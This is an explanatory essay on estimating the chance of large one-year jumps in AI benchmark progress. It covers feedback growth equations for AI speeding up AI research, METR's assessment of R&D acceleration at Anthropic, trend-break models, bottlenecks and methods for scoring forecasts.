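Every estimate so far treats the drift and the volatility as constants. The forecaster fits both to past years and assumes that next year's shock will come from the same distribution. If AI does part of the research, that assumption fails, because each advance speeds up later ones, so the drift depends on how advanced AI already is.

Past residuals contain almost no information about how much AI speeds up AI research, because they measure how unevenly progress went while people did nearly all the work. If AI contributed almost nothing to research before 2025, the strength of this feedback had almost no effect on scores from those years, so it can't be estimated from them.

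A change in the drift can matter more than the choice of tail. Suppose progress speeds up to 1.9 times its old rate. A three-year jump within one year means four years' worth of progress at the old rate, including the one year's worth expected anyway. That is only 2.1 years' worth at the new rate, of which one is expected, so the jump needs a shock of 1.1 new years. With Gaussian noise and a volatility ratio of 0.76, the chance of such a jump within one year rises from 1 in 25,000 to about 7 percent. If the volatility does not grow along with the drift, the chance rises to 1 in 350.

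### The growth equation

Economists who study this feedback adapt a standard equation for the growth of technology. Two recent papers do so for AI: Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. In a simplified form, the yearly growth rate *g* of algorithmic efficiency *A* is

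*g* = δ × (*L*^a × *E*^b × *A*^f)^λ × *A*^(−β)

The term in brackets is research effort, which grows with the number of researchers *L*, the compute *E* they use, and existing technology. Existing technology contributes because more efficient methods give better AI systems, which do more of the research. The exponent f measures how strong this effect is. The exponent λ is at most 1, because teams working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The last factor allows for ideas becoming harder to find. For example, developers could remove duplicated text from their training data only once, and the next gain takes more effort. δ is a constant.

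If staff and compute stay fixed, only *A* changes, and *g* is proportional to *A*^(λf − β). So growth speeds itself up if λf is greater than β, or

*F* = (λ/β) × f > 1

The ratio λ/β is the return to research, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. *F* is the strength of the whole feedback loop. With no new staff or chips, efficiency grows exponentially if *F* is exactly 1. Its growth slows if *F* is below 1, and if *F* is above 1, efficiency in theory reaches infinity on a finite date.

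In reality, staff and compute are growing. If *x* is their combined growth rate, *g* is steady when λ(*x* + f*g*) = β*g*, which gives

*g* = (λ/β) × *x* / (1 − *F*)

A loop too weak to sustain itself can therefore still make progress much faster. With *F* = 0.5, growth eventually doubles.

The table shows the equation's results over four years, with λ and β both set to 0.5 and no noise. Efficiency starts out tripling every year. Each figure is that year's progress, measured in years of progress at the starting rate.

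| Feedback *F* | Staff and compute | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant drift) | Triple every year | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.6 | Triple every year | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| 1 | Triple every year | 1.3 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 6.9 | 14.6 |
| 0.6 | Fixed | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| 1.4 | Fixed | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 9.6 |

With *F* = 1 and growing inputs, the third year contains a three-year jump even without a shock. A forecaster who assumed constant drift would have put the odds of such a year at 1 in 25,000. The feedback is hard to detect early, because in the first year it adds at most a third of a year of progress, and an ordinary shock at a volatility ratio of 0.76 is more than twice as large.

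The second and last rows are almost identical for two years, but the speed of progress levels off at 2.5 times its starting value in the second row and becomes infinite after about four and a half years in the last. Anyone watching only the benchmark scores would struggle to tell the two apart in time.

Feedback also makes the effects of shocks compound. In a random walk, a lucky year puts AI permanently ahead but doesn't change how fast it advances in later years. In the last row, one extra year of progress at the start makes all research 25 percent faster from then on. Symmetric shocks then produce a distribution of outcomes with a long tail on the fast side.

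### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on whether AI has begun to speed up AI research comes from one company, Anthropic. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, mostly for analysing the data.

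*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not try out the unreleased models or ask to. METR had the models' scores, and each model was placed on the same timeline as released models using the date when most employees gained access to it.

METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR described where the redactions mattered, but readers have to take much of the assessment on trust.

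Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The benchmark evidence comes from the company's own version of the ECI, on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Brinsa notes that the 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models. Other reasonable analyses, such as those that make different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well.

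Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also have exaggerated the speed-up.

Because of newer unreleased models, METR considered a lasting change in speed more plausible than a one-off gain. But in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reader who redrew METR's graph found that a jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also matched the data well. The two descriptions agree about the past year, but for the next year one predicts 0.6 extra years of progress and the other predicts 0.9.

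METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speedup. The other sources of progress must therefore have sped up by more than the overall factor of 1.9. If compute supplied half of the old growth and kept its pace, the other sources must now improve 2.8 times as fast as before.

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, but said this was substantially uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and one employee thought hiring was the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed. In informal polls, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. Research overall may speed up less than that, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait days for the result.

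Anthropic's own figures were also close to 2. In August it reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version of that report put the central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

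### How surprising the faster year was

If AI progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate for a year, it ends the year 0.9 years ahead of the old trend. A forecaster can estimate how likely a jump of that size would be from Gaussian noise alone, without any feedback from AI speeding up AI research.

| Speed relative to the earlier rate | Extra years | Chance with *c* = 0.76 | Chance with *c* = 0.28 |
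|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest alternative analysis) | 0.1 | 45% | 36% |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 0.4 | 30% | 8% |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 0.9 | 12% | 1 in 1,500 |
| 2.8 (top of the 95% interval) | 1.8 | 0.9% | 1 in 16 billion |

At the ratio of fast-improving technologies, a year like this should happen by luck about 12 percent of the time, or once in eight years. The speed-up alone is therefore weak evidence of feedback. The 12 percent also does not show that luck was the cause, because it does not account for everything else METR saw, including employees' reports about their work.

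The odds of 1 in 1,500 count against the view that progress has been steady since the trend break of 2024 and will stay so. They are not strong evidence against ordinary noise, because the ratio of 0.28 does not suit a single company and leaves out changes of speed like that break. The odds rise to 1 in 175 with a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom in place of the Gaussian.

The choice of ratio determines how much a forecaster should learn from the result. Suppose a forecaster had given a 10 percent chance in advance that AI would double Anthropic's pace, and that a year this fast would have had about a 50 percent chance if it did. Seeing such a year would raise the forecaster's 10 percent to 32 percent with *c* = 0.76, or to 99 percent with *c* = 0.28. Both figures are too high if METR chose October 2025 as the dividing line for its comparison because scores visibly began to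 climb then.

The 1.4 figure is closer to what a planner needs for the field as a whole, and it is unremarkable at either ratio. That could change as other companies automate their research or copy Anthropic's methods.

### Ways to build feedback into the estimate

The simplest method is to add a yearly chance *q* that progress switches to a faster regime. The chance of a jump is then

*P* = (1 − *q*) × *P*(jump at the old speed) + *q* × *P*(jump at the new speed)

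With *c* = 0.76, if progress switches to 1.9 times its old speed at the start of a year, the chance of a three-year jump in that year is 7 percent. If it switches to three times the old speed, the chance is 33 percent. If *q* is 5 percent, the two switches add 0.4 and 1.7 percentage points, respectively, to the yearly chance of a jump. The Gaussian noise adds only 0.004 points, so nearly all of the estimated chance comes from the assumed switch.

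Past trend breaks give some idea of how large a switch might be, but very little idea of how probable it is. Economists face the same problem. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026), Wachter and Wachter model rare booms in the productivity of the AI sector. They derive the size of a boom, a factor of about 2.7, from technology companies' planned investment, arguing that these companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. But they assume the probability of a boom, which they set at 50 percent per year for two years. For AI research, forecasters' probabilities of a threefold speed-up can be used in place of a measured probability.

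A regime switch treats the faster pace as a sudden event. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) examines whether the world economy has grown exponentially, with occasional steps in its growth rate, or has sped up continuously. In the model of continuous acceleration, the growth rate is proportional to output raised to a power *B*, with random shocks added. Growth is exponential if *B* is 0, but output goes to infinity in finite time if *B* is any higher. Roodman reasons, in an article for the funder Open Philanthropy, that a larger economy has more capacity to innovate and may therefore double faster. Because each shock changes the level of output on which later growth depends, the model gives a probability distribution for the date when output goes to infinity.

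*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* tests and rejects the hypothesis that *B* equals 1. In a comment on the essay, Roodman estimates *B* at about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BCE and replies that the important question is whether *B* is above 0. The rival view, that growth changed speed in a few separate episodes, is the regime switch described earlier.

Roodman's approach would suit AI well because it treats noise and feedback together, but researchers can't reuse his exponent, *B*, for AI. In the growth equation with fixed inputs, *B* corresponds to λf − β. If efficiency is initially tripling every year and *B* is 0.55, progress becomes infinite after 20 months. Estimating *B* for AI would require a long record of acceleration in AI itself, and the available record covers a few years in which staff and compute also grew rapidly.

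Cunningham and colleagues try instead to measure each link in the loop. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

1. the return to research, which they estimate as the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research effort
2. the percentage by which research effort rises when models gain one point on the ECI
3. the number of points that models gain when efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7 (one unit of its natural logarithm)

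For the first, they assume that efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which gives a return of 1. For the third, they use 6.5 points, based on the relation between models' scores and their training compute. The loop then sustains itself if one more point on the index raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

The observed effect seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when coding tools had no clear benefit. Engineers at Anthropic have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. A gain of 9 percent per point implies an *F* of about 0.6 (the second row of the earlier table). At that value, the loop would not sustain itself, but together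 with growing staff and compute it could double the speed of progress within about four years.

An extra point probably also helped research far less in early 2025 than it does now, so the current effect may be above the 9 percent average. Self-reports are a poor guide to the current effect. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below Anthropic's figure of four. Kwa (2026) of METR used a more objective measure: Anthropic's staff merge eight times as much code per day as they did in 2021–2024. If the code is as good and as concise as before, standard economic assumptions imply that coding agents alone make a researcher more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree with those assumptions.

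The first quantity is no more certain. The threefold growth in efficiency comes from data up to 2023. Epoch AI's best guess for all of training is tenfold, which would raise the return to 2.1 and lower the threshold from 15 to about 7 percent per point, below the observed 9. But at 6.5 points for each factor of 2.7, a tenfold gain in efficiency would add 15 points a year to the index, which is more than its total yearly gain and leaves no room for any contribution from compute. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's economists, Whitfill and Cunningham, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

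Tadepalli splits the feedback loop into efficiency, which is how much research AI can do per unit of compute, and capability, which is the range of tasks it can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, while improving capability alone forces developers to spread the same chips over more tasks. The loop therefore sustains itself only if the returns on both exceed 1, and the smaller return determines its speed. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability, derived from the growth of METR's time horizons, and 1.07 for efficiency, but both intervals extend well below 1. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their ranges, progress exploded in 49 percent of cases. The result depended most on the rate of efficiency gains, with explosions in 0 percent of cases in the slowest fifth of rates and 85 percent in the fastest fifth.

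That 49 percent is the probability that progress eventually accelerates without limit, not the yearly chance of a jump. Such an acceleration can still take a decade to add three years of progress. To get odds for next year, a forecaster has to run the equation forward from today's speed, as in the earlier table.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates when AI will fully automate coding and when it will reach superintelligence, far surpassing the best people at almost all mental work. Besides coding, it models research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. If taste improves fast enough as effective compute grows, it can sustain an acceleration by itself, which happened in 38 percent of simulations with one modeller's settings. In the median simulation with those settings, AI took five years to get from automated coding to superintelligence.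 The modeller's overall guess was two years, so they did not treat the model's output as a final estimate.

The main weakness is a parameter for whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Kwa shows that this parameter alone can move the forecast date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049, and doubts that anyone can define time horizons well enough to settle its value. Kwa's own model has only eight parameters. It leaves out research taste, so it forecasts when automation arrives but not how fast AI improves afterwards.

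| Method | Inputs with some measurement behind them | Inputs that rest mostly on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Regime switch | Size of past trend breaks | Yearly chance of a switch, size of the next one |
| Roodman | Exponent and shocks for world output | Exponent for AI |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Growth of staff and chips, effect of compute on scores, efficiency up to 2023 | Effect of better models on research, spending on AI researchers |
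| Tadepalli | Growth of time horizons, efficiency within wide limits | How far tasks can replace each other, whether past rates persist |
| AI Futures Project | Current growth of time horizons | Whether doublings get easier, time horizon needed for full automation, research taste |

The unmeasured inputs are mostly facts that AI companies know or could find out. For instance, there are no public figures on how much developers spend running AI as a researcher. OpenAI has said only that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. Until companies publish more, the regime switch is probably the best choice for estimating a jump, and the detailed models are more useful for judging whether its two numbers are reasonable.

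### Whether bottlenecks will hold progress near the trend

Many economists expect the feedback to be weak because research needs things that better AI does not supply, most importantly compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If researchers already have more ideas than they have chips to test them on, faster coding only adds to the experiments waiting to run.

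How tight this limit is depends on whether research labour can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data on four leading developers from 2014 to 2024. They got opposite results from two versions of their model, and the data don't show which version is right. In the basic version, labour and compute are substitutes, so adding many AI systems that do research could keep speeding up progress with the same chips. The second version allows for the need to make experiments larger as the largest models grow. In that version, labour and compute are complements, and the supply of chips soon limits progress.

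Some evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that labour was scarce too. One researcher told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that with AI they try far more ideas. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The supply of chips is also still growing, so the limit it places on research is rising for now.

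A second argument concerns training compute. Since the largest past gains in efficiency, such as the transformer's, grew with the size of the training run, better algorithms may be of little use without bigger runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *T* is training compute. Once efficiency *A* has caught up with *T*, further ideas add nothing until developers buy more chips. They also give a reply. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected ever larger runs. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work without it.

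The growth equation already includes diminishing returns, because its return to research comes from years in which ideas were getting harder to find. Diminishing returns are therefore a weaker objection than they seem. But that average return doesn't reflect that AI may speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Total efficiency rises 1.8-fold, and it can at most double, however efficient that process becomes. If efficiency triples every year, a doubling is less than eight months of progress. AI is likely to help most where a computer can check the result, as in making existing code run faster, but some of those gains are tightly limited. For example, code that already runs at half of a chip's peak speed can get at most twice as fast.

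People may be a bottleneck as well. In Tadepalli's model, the most research that a fixed staff can support is

*L* × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where α is the share of tasks that AI can do and σ measures how easily one task can replace another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for σ, automating half of all tasks allows at most six times as much research, even with unlimited chips. At 90 percent the ceiling is more than 300 times. On these assumptions, the need for people keeps progress near the trend only while AI still lacks a large share of the tasks. If tasks cannot replace each other at all, the ceilings fall to 2 and 10 times.

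AI progress might also speed up only on tasks with clear feedback, the kind METR's finding covers. A jump on the ECI could therefore come without a similar jump in work that is hard to grade, such as managing a project. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, though a narrow system might discover methods that improve everything else. Politics could also slow progress. Local opposition helped to stop at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

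Whitfill and Cunningham, writing for METR, find none of this evidence overwhelming and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. A short acceleration also matters for forecasting jumps. If research ran at twice its old speed for 18 months and then met a bottleneck, AI would still be a year and a half ahead of its trend. Bottlenecks are more likely to prevent the largest jumps. Gaining three extra years of progress within one year would require an average of four times the old speed, and developers would have to find the experiments, chips and data for it within that year.

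## A full estimate and how to test it

This estimate is of the probability that the best public score on the Epoch Capabilities Index gains at least one, two or three years of progress beyond the ordinary one between 5 December 2026 and 5 December 2027. A year of progress is fixed at 14 points. The record at the start is 174, so ordinary progress would take it to 188, and the three jumps would take it to at least 202, 216 and 230.

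### Adding the assumptions one at a time

Each row keeps the assumptions above it, except where it replaces one.

| Assumption | 1 extra year | 2 extra years | 3 extra years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, *c* = 0.28 | 0.02% | 1 in 2 trillion | Practically zero |
| *c* = 0.76 instead | 9.4% | 0.4% | 0.004% |
| Few data points: *c* could be 0.5, 0.76 or 1 | 9.2% | 0.9% | 0.05% |
| Half the weight on a heavy tail | 7.3% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
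| 20 percent yearly chance of a trend break | 19% | 7.4% | 2.9% |

The ratio of 0.28 comes from the reasoning models' records, and 0.76 from fast-improving technologies. AI has too few yearly changes to show which value is right, so the third row gives equal weight to three values from the historical range. The fourth row averages the Gaussian and a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, under which moderate shocks are rarer.

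The last row treats a trend break as a regime switch with a yearly chance *q*:

*P* = (1 − *q*) × *P*(noise) + *q* × *P*(break)

For three extra years, this is 0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 13.6%, or 2.9 percent.

### How likely another break is

The index shows one clear break, in September 2024, in about four years of data. If breaks arrive independently at a constant rate, the 95 percent confidence interval for the expected number in that period is 0.025 to 5.6. Dividing by four years gives a rate between one break every 160 years and 1.4 a year. The chance of at least one break in the next year, 1 − e^(−rate), is therefore between 0.6 and 75 percent.

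To get a single number, a forecaster can average over all possible rates, weighted by how well each fits the data. After *n* breaks in *T* years, the result is

*q* = 1 − [*T*/(*T* + 1)]^(*n* + *a*)

where *a* is 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on which of three common assumptions the forecaster makes about the rate before seeing any data. With one break in four years, *q* is 20, 28 or 36 percent. The estimate uses the lowest of these because the September 2024 break is itself part of the reason people study this series. If Claude Fable 5.2 turns out to mark a second break, the same formula gives 36 percent.

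The size of the next break is even less certain. A break like the last one would add about two extra years of progress in its first full year. The estimate assumes that the next one is equally likely to be half as large, the same size or twice as large, and that it falls on a random date within the year. With Gaussian noise at *c* = 0.76 added, a year with a break has a 65 percent chance of a one-year jump, 33 percent of a two-year jump and 14 percent of a three-year jump.

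The last row counts some trend breaks twice. Farmer and Lafond did not model breaks separately, so the breaks in their cost series are part of the noise, and 0.76 already includes some of them. A forecaster can avoid this by returning to Gaussian noise with *c* = 0.28 and adding only the breaks. The three chances are then 13, 5.7 and 2.5 percent. The double counting matters mainly for the one-year jump, which has a chance of 13 to 19 percent depending on the method.

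### Which assumptions matter most

This table changes one part of the full estimate at a time.

| Change | 1 extra year | 2 extra years | 3 extra years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 7.4% | 2.9% |
| Gaussian noise, *c* = 0.28 | 13% | 5.7% | 2.5% |
| Noise estimated from only five yearly changes | 25% | 9.6% | 3.6% |
| Gaussian tail only | 20% | 7.4% | 2.8% |
| Student t tail only | 17% | 7.5% | 3.0% |
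| Record falls back to the September trend line | 13% | 5.4% | 2.0% |
| Every break half as large as the last | 13% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| Every break twice as large as the last | 25% | 16% | 7.9% |
| *q* = 0.6% | 7.7% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| *q* = 75% | 50% | 25% | 10% |

Breaks account for 94 percent of the probability of a three-year jump, so that estimate depends almost entirely on how likely and how large a break is. The choice of tail, which changed the noise-only odds by a factor of 80, now hardly matters. For a one-year jump, breaks account for about 70 percent of the probability and ordinary noise for the rest, so the volatility ratio still noticeably affects the estimate.

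The estimate also depends on the starting point. On 5 December 2026, the trend line that Epoch AI fitted in September stood at 168.9. The record was about five points higher, though the two figures come from different versions of the index. If that gap is temporary, the record should gain only about nine points in the next year, which makes a jump of any size less likely.

### Reporting the result

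A usable report of the three-year figure could read: "There is about a 3 percent chance that the best public score on the Epoch Capabilities Index will rise by at least 56 points between 5 December 2026 and 5 December 2027. That would be three more years of progress than expected at 14 points a year. The chance ranges from 0.3 to 10 percent across the plausible rates of trend breaks. The estimate uses Epoch AI's trend data of 1 September 2026 and its record score of 174 from November."

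The statement should include the data version because Epoch AI revises old scores. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, even the two scores that fix the scale may change. If Epoch AI moved GPT-5 from 150 to 160 and left Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, every gain would be 50 percent larger, and a year of ordinary progress would appear to include a jump of half a year. A forecaster can avoid this by defining a year of progress as 70 percent of the gap between those two models and taking the starting and final records from the same version of the index.

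The method can also change. Epoch AI switched the ECI to a Bayesian model in November (Barry 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). Within days, Tim H (2026) pointed out that the results depend on how the new method treats perfect scores (*Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*).

### Scoring forecasts

A logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. Higher scores are better, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating their true beliefs. In April 2026, traders in Manifold's prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* gave a 28 percent chance to a year-end record between 170 and 175. If the record is still 174 on 31 December, their score will be ln 0.28, or −1.3. Someone who had spread the probability equally over the market's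 eight ranges would get −2.1.

A forecast of a continuous quantity is scored the same way, using the probability density at the outcome instead of a probability. The table shows scores for four hindcasts of the record one year ahead. Each hindcast starts from the record on its start date and adds a year of growth at the average rate since GPT-4. Both sets of scores assume *c* = 0.76 and calculate the extra years at the rate known at the time.

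| Start | Rate so far (points a year) | Forecast | Outcome | Extra years | Gaussian score | Student t score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2024 | 3.0 | 133.0 | 147.5 | 4.8 | −20.9 | −7.6 |
| 1 January 2025 | 9.3 | 152.0 | 155.1 | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| 1 July 2025 | 9.5 | 157.0 | 162.5 | 0.6 | −0.9 | −1.1 |
| 1 December 2025 | 10.0 | 163.1 | 174 | 1.1 | −1.7 | −2.4 |

The Student t distribution does much better overall, but only because of the hindcast from July 2024, just before the trend break. Its density for that outcome is about 600,000 times the Gaussian's. On the other three hindcasts combined, the Gaussian does slightly better.

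Even the July 2024 result depends on GPT-4's uncertain score. If GPT-4's true score is at the bottom of its 90 percent interval, the surprise shrinks from 4.8 extra years to 1.4, and the Gaussian does better on that hindcast too.

These hindcasts are also easier than real forecasts. They use scores from September 2026, which Epoch AI calculated with benchmark results that nobody had in 2024. The last outcome comes from the November version of the index. For a fair test, Epoch AI or someone else would have to keep every old version of the index, and forecasters would have to choose where to split the trend before seeing what came next.

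Another test is to count how often 90 percent intervals contain the outcome. The Gaussian interval extends 1.25 years on each side of the forecast and contains three of the four outcomes. The Student t interval extends only 1.03 years, because more of its probability lies close to the centre, and it contains two. The 13 records behind Epoch AI's trend line cannot serve as a test of its intervals, because the line was fitted to them.

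### How little a few years can show

Four hindcasts provide very little evidence about whether the intervals are right. Even with perfectly calibrated 90 percent intervals, there is a 34 percent chance that at least one of the four outcomes falls outside its interval. Distinguishing 90 percent coverage from 80 percent takes about 70 independent forecasts.

The hindcasts above are not independent, because their windows overlap and all the outcomes fall within 29 months. Making a new forecast every week would lengthen the table but add hardly any information. Farmer and Lafond deal with overlapping forecasts by comparing them with hindcasts on simulated data, which would work here too.

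Estimates for rare jumps are even harder to test. The full estimate puts the chance of a three-year jump at 2.9 percent, compared with 0.2 percent from noise alone. Each year without such a jump would slightly favour the lower figure, but it would take about 110 such years to increase its credibility relative to the higher figure by a factor of 20. A single three-year jump would favour the higher figure by a factor of 14.

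Forecasters can learn faster from smaller deviations. Three-month forecasts produce four outcomes a year, which can help estimate ordinary noise, although release dates strongly affect them. These outcomes provide little evidence about breaks in the trend, which account for most of the estimated probability of a large jump.

### What forecasters have predicted

Because the data constrain *q* so little, it is useful to compare estimates of it with forecasters' judgement. Farmer and Lafond recommend using expert opinion alongside statistical forecasts, but warn that experts can rely on the same information or have a stake in the answer. For example, forecasts of American nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

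In August 2025, METR published a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. It surveyed eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions. The participants forecast whether, before 2029, there would be a two-year period in which effective compute grew by at least as much as it did from the beginning of 2018 to the beginning of 2024. That would mean six years of progress in two, or a jump of four years.

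The experts' median answer was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. Both groups thought a sudden acceleration in physical computing power unlikely, and saw the most potential in post-training. When they were asked to assume that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' answer rose only to 20.5 percent, while the superforecasters' rose to 18 percent. Better-than-human scores on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, would have given either group little new information, because many participants already expected AI to reach them by 2027.

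The study defined effective compute, the difficult part of the question, as how much more compute a team would have needed to match the newer model using the older algorithms, with about three months to adapt them. No single benchmark can compare models as far apart as those of 2018 and 2024, so the definition relied on a hypothetical panel of experts judging the models' economic value. METR saw signs that participants had interpreted the terms differently. Experts generally took a threefold speed-up to imply artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks, but superforecasters were split. METR also calls some of the combined figures fragile because answers to several questions differed by factors of hundreds or more.

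The result so far depends heavily on how the question is worded. From December 2024 to December 2026, the record on Epoch AI's index rose from 136.6 to 174, or 37 points. If the baseline is the pace of the non-reasoning models, 6.4 points a year, six years of progress would be 38 points, so AI has almost met the condition already.

A calculation based on compute gives a very different answer. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year from 2018 to 2024 and algorithmic efficiency grew threefold a year, effective compute grew about six-million-fold in total. At Cunningham and colleagues' rough rate of 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase, that would have added about 100 points, nearly three times the actual gain. METR's more recent finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before does not settle the question either, because it covers only one company and uses 2024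 and 2025 as the baseline.

The condition can still be met later. The last two-year period that counts begins in January 2027, and a speed-up that starts after that would have to more than triple the pace to meet the condition. In the full estimate above, a break of the largest size, which raises the pace to 3.4 times its old level, has a 6.7 percent chance of happening each year. This roughly matches the pilot's answers, but the agreement is weak support for either estimate because the break sizes were also a judgement.

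Other forecasts have been too high in some areas and too low in others. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, the researcher Ajeya Cotra reviewed her predictions for 2025. She had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark but predicted only about half of the AI companies' actual revenue. In January 2026, her median forecast for the year-end record on Epoch AI's index was 169, almost exactly what one would get by extending the index's recent growth of 15.5 points a year. Claude Fable 5.2 scored five points higher than her forecast in November. Her forecast for METR's time horizon seemed clearly too low by early March, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*.

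The traders on Manifold did better, with a median of about 174 in April, though they had seen three more months of progress. Forecasters as a group were also about right on benchmarks in 2025, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

Several forecasters have since raised their expectations. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a change from expecting slightly slower progress in 2026 than in 2025 to expecting considerably faster progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which both groups expected AI to have a greater impact by 2040 than they had expected nine months earlier. These changes are a reason not to set *q* at the bottom of its range, but they are not independent evidence, because the forecasters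 were reacting to the same models and benchmarks.

### Checking someone else's estimate

- Look for a named measure, exact dates, a threshold in points and a rule for revised scores.
- Check that the volatility describes how much yearly progress varies. The error bar on the average growth rate is a different quantity.
- Find out where the data begin. If they start just after a trend break, the estimate needs a separate chance of another break. If they include the break, adding that chance counts it twice.
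- Ask how much of the probability comes from measured noise and how much from an assumed break.
- Remove or change one influential data point, such as GPT-4's score, and see whether the answer survives.
- Count the independent outcomes behind any claim of accuracy. Hundreds of overlapping hindcasts can come from only two or three years.
- Ask whether a jump in the measure would matter for the decision at hand. The two models at the top of Epoch AI's index in November 2026 both failed to meet its standard for an employee when Hong tested them on real work tasks.
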